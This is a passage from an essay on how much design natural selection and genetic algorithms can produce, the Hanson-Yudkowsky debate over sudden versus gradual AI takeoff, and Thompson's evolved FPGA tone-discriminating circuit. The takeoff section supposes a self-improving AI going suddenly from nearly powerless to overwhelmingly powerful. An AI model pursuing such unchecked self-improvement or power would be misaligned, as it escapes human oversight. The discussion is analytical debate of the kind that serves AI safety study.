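In 1999 the physicist David MacKay challenged Worden's limit using a model with recombination. The model is a biological version of OneMax, in which the fitness of a genome of G bits is its number of ones. In each generation the population doubles, and then the fitter half breeds.

In a population of random 10,000-bit genomes, the average genome has 5,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 50, which is half the square root of 10,000. The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the half of the population with the most ones raises the average by about 40, to 5,040. When the survivors mix their genes, some offspring get more ones than either parent and others get fewer. This restores the spread, so the next round can gain nearly 40 more. The gains shrink as ones become common, but a large population would reach all ones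 in about 200 generations, compared with 5,000 at one bit per generation.

Without recombination, the initial variety runs out quickly. The best of a thousand random strings has about 5,160 ones, and once its copies have taken over, only new mutations can add more. MacKay found that such a population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, the gain is on the order of the square root of the genome's length, so recombination helps more in longer genomes. For a genome of 100 million bits, the gain would be thousands of bits per generation.

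### The 25-megabyte bound that failed

Yudkowsky also tried to calculate how much useful information a mammal's genome can hold. Copying errors constantly damage the genome, and selection has to remove the damage as fast as it appears. A severe mutation kills its first bearer, while one with only a 0.01% chance of killing may spread to 10,000 individuals before one of them dies of it. On average, each harmful mutation therefore causes one death, however mild it is, which biologists summarise as "one mutation, one death". Every meaningful DNA letter therefore takes about the same amount of selection to maintain.

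Yudkowsky reasoned that if mammals have about one bit of selection per generation and one error per 100 million letters of DNA, selection can maintain at most about 100 million letters. Each letter holds two bits, so the information in DNA that specifies a human would have to fit into 25 megabytes. He thought complex animals had probably reached their limit long ago, and that evolution had since been replacing old complexity with new instead of adding to the total.

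Yudkowsky then checked the result with a small simulation in which each couple had four offspring and the better half survived, but the simulation didn't match his result. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote it and reported that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Under that rule, a mutation rate ten times lower would allow a hundred times as much information, not just ten times as much as Yudkowsky had reasoned. The entire human genome could then be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying his calculation had failed. He advised readers to cite only the older arguments of the biologist George Williams and the Human Genome Project's finding that people have fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes.

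The mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. If individuals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, random mating gives that number a standard deviation of about 100. When the worse half dies, the survivors carry about 80 fewer mutations than the original average. Selection can then offset about 80 new mutations per individual each generation.

Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, reaches the same rule through a thought experiment. Alice, a prisoner, can send Bob a message only by catching wild fruit flies, breeding them selectively in her cell and releasing the last generation. Bob then catches one of these flies and reads its genome. The longest message she can send measures how much information selection can put into a genome. With a mutation rate of 1 in 1,000, a population of identical short genomes can carry about 700 bits,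 compared with about 115,000 bits in a simple model of sexual reproduction with very long genomes. Hardly any single position in those long genomes is reliable, but the positions together carry the message, much as in an error-correcting code. Asexual populations get little benefit from the extra length.

In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) consider it unreliable to measure this information by counting the parts of the genome where changes reduce fitness, because a position can matter to the organism today even if selection never chose the nucleotide there. They put the human genome at about 700 megabytes and note that small changes usually reduce fitness in at least 7% of it. Counting that portion would give 49 megabytes of information, nearly twice Yudkowsky's bound.

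### Do the effects of genes add up?

Worden replied to MacKay in 2022. He mainly objects to MacKay's assumption that every good bit adds the same amount to fitness regardless of the other bits. Proteins don't work like this, since how a protein folds depends on its whole sequence. Many processes in a cell are chains of chemical reactions, each of which needs its own enzyme, so fitness is at least a product of many terms, and it is zero if any term is zero. Eyes and brains make the problem worse, because their parts have to fit together. Worden also objects that MacKay's "fit" bits have no clear relation to anything a biologist can observe.

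He illustrates his own view with an innovation, such as a sense organ for electric fields, that needs 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 right at once is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in stages. Suppose it takes ten stages of four bits, each stage gives a 2% advantage, and one individual in 16 has the right four bits by chance. Each stage then needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. All ten take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the time new variants take to appear.

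In MacKay's model, though, replacing a sum with a product changes less than Worden suggests. Only the ranking of individuals determines which ones breed, and a product ranks them the same way as the sum of its factors' logarithms, as long as no factor is zero. The objection is much stronger when one missing part makes the others useless, or when a change that helps in one genome does harm in another. The sense-organ example also follows a single innovation whose stages come in sequence, whereas MacKay's result depends on many independent innovations spreading at the same time, as they could in a sexual species. Worden says the example is not a rigorous argument.

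How far evolution can improve a genome depends heavily on how much its genes interact. Peck and Waxman compare two extremes in a standard model of evolution. If no genes interact, a population that starts from a random genome always reaches the best possible one, which means changing about three quarters of its DNA letters. If every letter affects the usefulness of every other, a genome of five million letters reaches a local optimum, where any further single change would be harmful, after only about 17 improvements. Only one letter in 300,000 has then changed, so almost the entire sequence is still random. Real organisms lie between these extremes, and interactions are very common in them.

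Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound that doesn't require the effects of genes to add up. The information gained in a generation can't exceed the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. This bound can exceed Worden's limit by a factor as large as the population size, but only when selection on each gene is weak. When selection is strong, a mutation may take over in one generation, though a slower takeover would have given the same final result with less selection in total. They calculate that a population of 10,000 could in theory gain 600 million bits in a million generations, or 600 per generation, but they think it unlikely that human ancestors did.

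One bit per generation is therefore not a universal law for sexual species, but it may still be a fair description of how fast most of them evolve. Yudkowsky kept it on those grounds after he withdrew the 25-megabyte figure. If it is, brains must contain fairly little design, which would leave engineers less to discover. Worden assumes that brains received a tenth of a bit per generation over about 100 million generations, which gives at most ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is a hundredth of the storage Turing allowed for his thinking machine. Worden adds that the brain grew rapidly in human ancestors for only about two million years, so at most a few percent of its design can be new since our split from other primates.

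### Which limits apply to a computer

Most of the delay in Yudkowsky's formulas comes from the way genes spread, and a programmer can remove it. A genetic algorithm that selects parents by roulette wheel has the same handicap as natural selection. A string that scores 103 among strings that score 100 gets 1.03 copies on average, and has the same 6% chance of taking over as an equally beneficial mutation in nature. If the program instead ranks the strings and always keeps the best one, it never loses an improvement. It can also fill the population with copies in one generation, whereas the mutation in Yudkowsky's example takes 768 generations to spread.

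Programmers can also make selection much stronger than any mammal could survive, but they pay for it in evaluations. If the program keeps only the best of several offspring, its choice supplies at most this much information:

| Offspring evaluated | Bits supplied at most | Bits per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 10 | about 0.01 |

Very strong selection also uses up the variety in the population. Hledík and colleagues note that selection beyond a certain strength speeds up immediate progress but reduces what the search achieves in the long run. Watkins suggests that genetic algorithms might in principle accumulate the most information with genomes so long that mutation keeps the population from becoming uniform. This is nearly the opposite of replacing the whole population with copies of the winner.

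Recombination saves generations, but on a computer it can take more evaluations than hill-climbing, which improves a single candidate by random changes. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, extend MacKay's models to compare genetic algorithms with hill-climbing. For the same 10,000-bit genome, MacKay's sexual population, with 1,000 offspring per generation, needs about 200,000 evaluations to reach all ones. A hill-climber that starts with 5,000 ones, flips one random bit at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 91,000. Recombination therefore helps most when a computer can score many candidates in parallel.

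Real searches gain far less than half a bit per evaluation because most random variations are no improvement, and choosing between two useless variants adds nothing to the design. At the full half bit, ten million bits would take only 20 million evaluations, so the information limits themselves don't look like a serious obstacle for a computer.

The fitness function can help, because it can reward intermediate steps that would bring no benefit in nature. In Worden's example of the sense organ, each stage turns up in one candidate in 16. A program that detects each stage and keeps it needs about 160 evaluations for all ten, since it doesn't have to wait for each stage to spread through a population. If it can detect only the finished organ, it needs about a trillion. At a thousand evaluations per second, the first search takes a fraction of a second and the second takes 35 years. But someone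 has to know which intermediate steps to reward, and for intelligence that may require much of the understanding that evolutionary search was supposed to make unnecessary.

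## The dispute over sudden jumps and gradual growth

A process that is slow on average can still advance in bursts, and an observer who sees almost no change between two bursts might conclude that none will ever come. Yudkowsky and Hanson have argued since the 1990s about whether evolution works this way and whether AI will. Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps, while Hanson expects small improvements that add up.

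### The exchange of 1998

An early round of the dispute took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people with high hopes for future technology. Hanson asked why an isolated AI that rewrites itself should find a long series of easy, large improvements. He wrote that people have been improving themselves for a hundred thousand years, and their experience suggests that the easy improvements come first and later ones are harder. The whole economy improves together, and most of its growth comes from small steps because easy large ones are very rare.

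In his reply of 8 September, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted this picture of human genetic evolution, but only for the past 50,000 years. On any larger scale he disagreed with Hanson and thought punctuated equilibrium was the rule: "slow stability for eons, then a sudden leap". His example was the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, which he called a very sharp event. He argued that a fundamental breakthrough opens the way to several large gains, and slow optimisation follows until the next breakthrough. He saw the same pattern in AI research, with a few big successes, such as neural networks, among a great many failures.

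Yudkowsky also made an argument that doesn't depend on fossils. Evolution improves people, but a self-improving machine improves itself, so each gain in intelligence either makes it efficient enough to find the next one or doesn't. He therefore expected such a machine to alternate between sharp rises and standstills, with slow progress only when people helped it or added computing power.

### Punctuated equilibrium

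The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould introduced the term "punctuated equilibrium" in 1972. Many of their colleagues expected fossils to show species changing gradually into new ones, and blamed gaps in the fossil record when they didn't. Eldredge and Gould thought the lack of gradual change was largely real. They argued that most species change little in form during the few million years they exist, and that most change happens when a new species splits off, typically in a small population isolated at the edge of the old species' range. If the new species later spreads, its fossils appear abruptly elsewhere.

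Eldredge and Gould used "abruptly" to mean quickly on a geological timescale, not in a single leap. Gould later suggested about 1% of a species' lifetime as a yardstick. For a species that lasts four million years, that is 40,000 years, or 1,600 generations of 25 years. The formula in the previous section gives about 460 generations for a mutation with a 3% advantage to spread through a population of a thousand. Ordinary selection therefore has time for a few such changes one after another, and for many more if they spread at the same time.

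Their theory concerns the shape of bones and shells, which is only loosely related to what an animal can do. A long period without change also doesn't prove that improvements were hard to find. A species may stay the same because it already suits its surroundings, so selection removes most departures from the usual form. An evolutionary run on a computer can instead stall because better candidates exist but the search hasn't reached them.

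The Cro-Magnons are a poor example of a leap because modern humans had lived in Africa for well over 100,000 years before they settled in Europe. Their sudden appearance there largely reflects migration. Biologists still disagree about how common punctuated equilibrium is. Even if it were universal, it would show only that species often change within tens of thousands of years, which both Yudkowsky and Hanson could accept.

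### A steady process with a sudden result

Yudkowsky's later argument doesn't require evolution to make sudden jumps. He and Hanson debated the matter on their shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.) Yudkowsky describes both natural selection and human thought as optimisation, by which he means hitting a small target in a vast space of possibilities. For most of the history of life, selection produced new organisms while the way it worked hardly changed. Sexual reproduction was one of the few exceptions. Then selection produced the human brain, which could design things far faster than selection could.

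One of his posts is a dialogue between two observers who have seen everything on Earth up to the first hominids. The Believer thinks brains will one day be able to design complex machines in mere centuries. The Skeptic answers that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genome with hominids, should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer's boldest forecast, that a billion years from now brains will be able to design a thousand-part machine in ten years, turned out to be far too cautious. The dialogue is a good warning against extrapolation, but it doesn't show when to ignore a trend, since a believer in any wild idea could make the same argument.

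Yudkowsky (2013) makes a more substantial argument in a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He reasons that if each gain in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. But by his figures, our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from Australopithecus to Homo erectus and only 1.8 million to get from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens. He admits that nobody has measured how much intelligence was gained in each interval, but it seems to him that brain size, tools and the anatomy of speech advanced at a steady or slightly rising rate.

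Yudkowsky also cites as evidence the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. A mutation might let the brain do the same work on 19%. If additional thinking were worth little, selection would then favour a smaller brain and save the energy, just as people whose rooms are bright enough spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Hominid brains grew instead, and he concludes that better ways of thinking made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

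He also thinks that strongly diminishing returns would have left us with close rivals. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has monopolised poison by being far better at it than the rest. If language had become much harder to improve after the first crude version, chimpanzees should have had time to develop a crude version too. This argument is weaker, because other species may never have been under selection for language.

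Suppose programmers make one improvement to an AI, and the AI uses it to find k more of the same size, each of which leads to k more. If k is below 1, the total number of improvements is 1/(1 − k), which is two when k is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. If k is 1 or above, the process continues until something lowers k. A small, steady increase in k can therefore have a sudden result. Yudkowsky explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, where k was the number of new neutrons each neutron produced. When k was 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled every two minutes.

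Yudkowsky thinks AI could go well beyond 1. If blind selection could keep improving brains with roughly constant effort, a machine whose effort grows with every improvement should improve at an increasing rate. This is quite different from the 1998 claim, since evolution is now the example of steady growth and the jump comes from feedback. The inference works only if improvements are no harder for the machine to find than they were for evolution. Yudkowsky expects them to be easier, because a designer with foresight can reach designs that selection almost never reaches, such as the wheel.

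### Chimpanzee and human brains in figures

Human origins are the main evidence for both sides. According to Carleton University, the human brain weighs about three pounds and the chimpanzee's less than a pound. The table uses rounded weights in grams and common estimates of the number of neurons. The encephalisation quotients, which compare a brain's size with the size expected for an animal of the same weight, come from a textbook published by Macmillan.

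| | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain weight | about 400 g | about 1,350 g | 3.4 |
| Neurons | about 28 billion | about 86 billion | 3.1 |
| Encephalisation quotient | 2.5 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Time since the common ancestor | about 6 million years | the same | 1 |

Yudkowsky's estimate that the human brain is around four times the size of a chimpanzee's is slightly high, but he is right that evolution did not need a hundred times as much hardware to get from an ape to a person. Intelligence also depends on more than the amount of hardware. An African elephant has more neurons than a human, about 250 billion, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement.

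The human brain doesn't contain an obvious new organ either. Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved* reports that Katerina Semendeferi and her colleagues scanned 10 humans, 15 great apes, four lesser apes and five monkeys. They found that the human frontal cortex, which many had thought was unusually large, is the size expected for a primate brain as big as ours. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's work suggests that part of our advantage comes from a small change in how brains are organised more than 60 million years ago, soon after primates separated from their rodent-like relatives.

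Six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years. If selection adds about one bit of design per generation, our lineage gained at most 30 kilobytes in that time, across the brain and the rest of the body. Yudkowsky's side can point out that this is a small amount of design to have led from termite-fishing to spacecraft.

Brain growth was slow on a human scale. Most of it took place in the last two million years. An increase from 400 to 1,350 grams over that time averages about half a gram every thousand years, far less than the difference between two people chosen at random. Earthguide's *Basic Musings on Big Brains* describes the growth as a very slow process and as a feedback loop in which larger brains created conditions that favoured still larger ones. But two million years is less than half a percent of the time since our ancestors separated from those of the octopus, so the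 growth looks like a jump when plotted over that whole period.

These figures are also consistent with another explanation of why brains grew. According to National Geographic's *Q: Why don't apes have bigger brains?*, Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argue that other apes can't eat enough to support larger brains. If food was the limit, a better diet could have let hominid brains grow without any improvement in how they worked. That would greatly weaken Yudkowsky's argument from energy, since people also use more light when energy gets cheaper, even if the bulbs are no better.

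### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a different answer to the argument from human origins in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Chimpanzees are nearly useless at science and technology, but evolution selected them for having offspring in a forest, not for these skills. The gap between chimpanzees and humans may therefore show only that the relevant abilities became useful for reproduction late and then improved quickly. It doesn't show that evolution had selected for engineering ability for hundreds of millions of years before abruptly producing it.

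A genetic algorithm can produce the same illusion. Suppose its strings have 10,000 bits, but the fitness function counts ones only in the first 9,000. In a large population, the last 1,000 positions keep about 500 ones, however long the run lasts. If the programmer then changes the function to count ones in those positions too, a population that recombines as in MacKay's model can fill them with ones in about 80 generations. Someone who had recorded only those positions would see a long standstill followed by a leap, although the search had made no breakthrough.

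Developers, by contrast, are always trying to make AI useful. If a slightly better system is slightly more useful, they will build and sell it before anyone builds a vastly better one. Christiano therefore expects a less capable AI to transform the economy before a much more capable one arrives.

He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even the four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in modern times.

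Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He thinks selection on hominid brains almost certainly became stronger, since competition between humans depends more on brains than competition between scorpions does. In his view, the gap between chimpanzee and human minds may then be very large and produced by a great deal of selection. But this concession makes the six million years a weaker example of how much a little optimisation can achieve.

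Christiano's argument also has a weak point. Developers don't work equally hard on every useful ability, and they may ignore some for years because nobody knows how to train or measure them. When someone finds a way, that ability could improve as abruptly as the last 1,000 bits. How much such a jump would affect AI as a whole depends on which ability was neglected.

### Culture as the carrier of the human advantage

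Hanson explains the human advantage mainly by culture. Chimpanzees learn a good deal during their lives, but most of that knowledge is lost when they die. Humans use language to pass on what they learn, and their free hands and wide travels gave them more uses for it. His account therefore does not require a great improvement in brain design to explain why humans took over the planet.

Some arithmetic makes this more plausible. Suppose a community invents one new skill per generation and passes on a share r of the skills it already has. Its stock of skills will settle at 1/(1 − r), the same formula as for the self-improving AI. That is two skills when r is 50%, ten when it is 90%, and a hundred when it is 99%. Slightly more reliable teaching can thus lead to ten times as much culture, even if individuals are no more inventive.

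Recent history supports Hanson. Brain size has hardly changed in the last 30,000 years, but farming, writing and industry all appeared within about the last 12,000. Anyone who attributes the Moon landing to brain size must therefore explain the long delay. The brain's internal design may have changed a little over those 30,000 years, but most of what makes our lives different from those of the Cro-Magnons must be accumulated knowledge.

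Culture doesn't make the human case gradual, though. Hanson himself thinks culture brought only minor benefits until it passed a threshold. He argues that AI can't cross the same threshold again, because it already starts with access to human knowledge.

In considering this objection, Yudkowsky is willing to believe that humans crossed a threshold in communication, but he doubts that they are 99% of the way across. People still have to teach each other slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AI systems might copy complete skills to one another. He recognises the counterargument that the first 1% may bring most of the benefit, but replies that the printing press came long after speech and writing and still seems to have made an enormous difference.

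He adds that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains. Hanson replies to such comparisons that many people can't work at the top levels of science either, and nobody has shown that their brains lack some special component. He thinks chimpanzees can't do even simple jobs in our society because, like most animals, they refuse to take orders. That reasonably explains why they can't do these jobs, but it explains less well why they don't do mathematics.

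### Many small improvements

Hanson's broader case draws on economic research, which he says finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that the rare broad ones usually need many small ones to support them. His favourite example is Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools, including tools for building tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with the right insights could ever improve itself far beyond everyone else, this one should have had a chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that even seeing modern software in advance would have helped the team much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of users.

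Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a tool makes an activity 50% more productive, and that activity is 5% of what a team does, the team gains about 2.5%. If the activity is half of what the team does, the gain is 25%, which may be enough to find the next improvement. The mouse made editing easier but didn't improve the writer's brain, whereas an AI might improve its own equivalent of a brain. This explains why Engelbart failed but doesn't show that an AI would succeed. Hanson objects that economies already contain many loops in which growth in one thing speeds growth in another, and these usually add up to steady exponential growth.

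According to Hanson, overall growth has accelerated suddenly and lastingly only three times in the past few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, a better way to spread innovations seems to have been the key. The gains also became less concentrated. Chimpanzees could not acquire human genes, but countries that industrialised late could copy those that industrialised first.

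Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that AI could bring very rapid change. Hanson has predicted that the economy will double every few months or faster once machines can do human work. They disagree about how likely a single AI is to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson puts the chance at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky puts it at more than 10%.

Yudkowsky complains that arguments from past cases turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky compares it with the origin of life and of human minds. The survey by AI Impacts partly avoids this problem by counting sudden jumps in many technological trends. It found few very large ones, even among cases chosen because they seemed likely to contain them, so someone who predicts one for AI needs a specific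 reason. Feedback might be such a reason, because AI could help to design its own successors and few of the technologies in the survey could.

The two men also disagree about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thinks it depends mostly on architecture, the basic way a mind works, and that a few deep insights could greatly improve it. Hanson thinks it depends mostly on content, a vast store of knowledge and small skills. He often points out that EURISKO, an early self-modifying program that Yudkowsky admired, led its creator, Doug Lenat, to conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Yudkowsky is also optimistic about architecture because human reasoning has many known flaws. Hanson answers that you can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

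### Ideas that become harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that improvement would slow down even if an AI did most of the research itself. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but those that remain are warier and live in deeper water. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

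Computer chip makers doubled capacity at regular intervals between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so they had to double their research effort about every ten years to maintain the pace. Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from who is working on it.

Bottlenecks could slow progress further. If a tenth of a computation's running time can't be reduced, the computation can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the rest improves.

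Falling productivity doesn't by itself rule out acceleration. Chip research kept pace because effort grew as productivity fell. If AI made research effort double every year instead of every ten, and nothing else held the work up, chip progress would accelerate. Thorstad's figures are therefore best read as a measure of how strong the feedback would have to be. Yudkowsky's evidence from hominids can't show that the feedback is strong enough, because selection on brains may have increased over the same period.

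Thorstad is arguing against sustained, accelerating growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is a larger claim than a capability jump. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. A single breakthrough could put AI decades ahead of its trend, and further progress could then run into the difficulties he describes.

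### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

| Question | A jump is more likely if | Gradual growth is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| What separates human thinking from that of apes? | A few changes to the brain made most of the difference. | Many small changes did, or culture did. |
| How long did evolution select for the abilities in question? | For a long time, with little result until late. | Only recently, with steady results. |
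| What makes an AI more capable? | A few insights into how a mind should work. | Large amounts of knowledge and many small techniques. |
| Does research become harder faster than AI can add to the research effort? | No. | Yes. |
| How quickly do improvements spread? | The project that finds them keeps them. | Competitors soon copy them. |

Genetics may eventually help with the first two. Yudkowsky has moved somewhat towards Hanson's view on the last, because chess programs improved faster once their programmers shared the code. He still thinks that if the feedback is strong enough, a lead of a few days could become decisive before anyone can copy it.

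He also makes a testable prediction. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of Homo erectus, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach the human level. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce Homo erectus and less than two million more to produce humans, and the two species share most of their brain structures. But the comparison assumes that AI develops in roughly the same order as animals did. Yudkowsky allows that engineers might match Homo erectus on most problems with a system that works quite differently, as they matched human players at chess. In that case, the time evolution took to get from Homo erectus to us would tell them very little about how far they still had to go.

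## Whether designers can understand what evolution produces

The case for evolutionary search depends on people being able to select a machine for its behaviour without knowing how it works. For example, in the 1990s a researcher at the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit that did its job almost perfectly, although the researcher couldn't explain how. Later analysis explained much of how the circuit worked.

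### A circuit without a clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the 1996 experiment. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be changed by software. It contains a grid of small cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours. Thompson used only a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. Eighteen bits set each cell's function and connections, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete circuit.

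The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer could do this easily with a clock or a few external components to time the input, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible with a hundred such cells.

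Thompson's genetic algorithm began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with a 70% probability of crossover and an average of 2.7 bits flipped by mutation. Every candidate ran on the real chip, not in a simulation. The computer loaded it, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and measured the output voltage. Each evaluation took five seconds, and 5,000 generations of 50 candidates took two to three weeks.

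The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, regardless of which was higher. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1, and the search had failed because small improvements didn't raise the score. He also found that a circuit that merely connected the input to the output could get a small positive score from quirks of the measurement. Such circuits were a local optimum, so he adjusted the formula to give them zero. He had to think carefully about the test, though he didn't need a theory of how the circuit should work.

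### From a copied tone to a clean signal

Thompson kept an oscilloscope connected to the chip and photographed the output of the best circuit at various points in the run:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always high | Always high |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Roughly a copy of the input |
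| 1,100 | Almost perfectly high | Not steadily high |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low | High |

At generation 3,500 the circuit still produced occasional spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Another thousand generations made no visible difference.

The search changed its approach as it progressed. By generation 1,400 it had replaced a neat response to the lower tone with a messy one that separated the two tones better. According to Thompson, the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer. The cells of an FPGA are amplifiers made of a few transistors. Digital designers follow rules that keep these amplifiers almost entirely in one of two states, so that they can treat them as logic gates and ignore the voltages in between. The experiment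 didn't enforce those rules, and the circuit used the voltages in between.

At some point between generations 2,550 and 2,800, the outputs for the two tones also swapped. The score didn't depend on which tone produced the higher voltage, so the swap didn't lower it. Thompson's graphs of the population's scores and genetic variety suggest that something unusual happened near generation 2,660, but he doesn't link it to the swap.

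He left the evolutionary history to a companion paper. Harvey and Thompson (1997), in *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way*, found that the 50 strings were very similar to one another but moved far through the space of possible strings during the run. Harvey and Thompson suggest that neutral mutations may have been crucial. If so, some of the changes needed for a new kind of circuit may have happened while the score stayed the same.

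### Cells that had no connection to the output

To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson first removed every cell and wire with no path to the output, which left about half of them. A program then chose cells at random, fixed their outputs at a constant 0 or 1, and kept the change if the circuit performed as well as before. Some cells had such a small effect that the program missed it, so Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. In the end, he could fix all but 32 of the 100 cells without affecting the circuit's behaviour.

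Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. One sent the result of its logical operation nowhere, yet the circuit worked very badly when Thompson held that result constant. Two working connections also passed through the cell, but he left those alone. According to a digital designer's diagram, the change should have had no effect. Thompson suspected that the cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs another nearby.

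The circuit also depended on temperature. It had no clock, so it could measure time only through physical properties of the chip, many of which change with temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that occurred during the run. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the higher tone began to drop briefly from 5 volts to 0. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output for the lower tone began to jump briefly from 0 to 5 volts.

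He then moved the final population to a different corner of the same chip. The previous best circuit scored about 7% lower there, but another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect. After a hundred more generations, or about seven hours of testing, the population had a perfect circuit again. On a second chip of the same type, the evolved circuit worked less well, but it did not fail completely, contrary to some popular accounts.

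A more recent experiment did produce complete failures. The manufacturer had discontinued Thompson's chip, and its successors used secret formats for their configuration bits, which prevented this kind of experiment for nearly two decades, until other engineers worked out the format of a cheap modern FPGA. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, on this FPGA and copied it to three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and a stronger signal at a completely different frequency on the third.

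Whitley and colleagues also tried a simple oscillator they had designed by hand. It worked on all four chips, at frequencies between 9.4 and 9.9 million cycles per second. Small manufacturing differences therefore also affect hand-designed circuits that run without a clock, but here they changed the frequency by only about 6%. The evolved circuit seems to have relied on details that the hand-designed one did not need.

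### What later analysis explained

Thompson and a Sussex colleague, Paul Layzell, later put considerable effort into finding out how the tone circuit worked. They noticed that its output changed only when the input fell from high to low, so they tried single pulses instead of tones. Within 200 billionths of a second after a single pulse ended, the output settled at the right value for that pulse's length.

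This made the circuit even harder to explain, because it seemed to be completely inactive during the pulse. The two researchers divided the circuit into three parts. When the input went high, the logic forced the first two parts into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second, while the third held the output steady. The pulses lasted 2,500 to 25,000 times as long as that. The researchers measured the chip's power consumption, led signals from every internal loop to the outside, and built a detector for pulses too short to observe directly, but they found no activity with any of these tests.

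Something in the chip must nevertheless have recorded the length of the pulse, because the first part started to oscillate differently after a long pulse than after a short one. The other two parts converted this difference into a steady output. The researchers understood the conversion well enough to reproduce it in a simulation, but they never established what recorded the pulse's length. Their best guess was parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and components to store a little electric charge, which might build up or drain away during the pulse. The circuit didn't work when they simulated all of it or when they built a copy from separate chips, so the effect depended on something particular to the FPGA.

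For another clue, the researchers compared the first circuit in the run that had responded to the difference between the tones with its immediate ancestor, which hadn't. Their logic diagrams were identical. The mutations responsible for the new response had changed only details that a digital designer would regard as irrelevant, such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

The analysis largely explained the role of the unconnected cells. All of them lay on or beside the route signals took from the first part to the others, and the timing of those signals was critical. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells, which suggests that the cells fine-tuned the delays.

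It also provided evidence about the circuit's long-term behaviour, which the fitness tests couldn't. Some circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, and a five-second test is unlikely to reveal this. In this circuit, the high half of every input cycle returned the logic to the same fixed state, so errors were unlikely to build up over weeks. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident about its long-term behaviour without knowing how it measured time.

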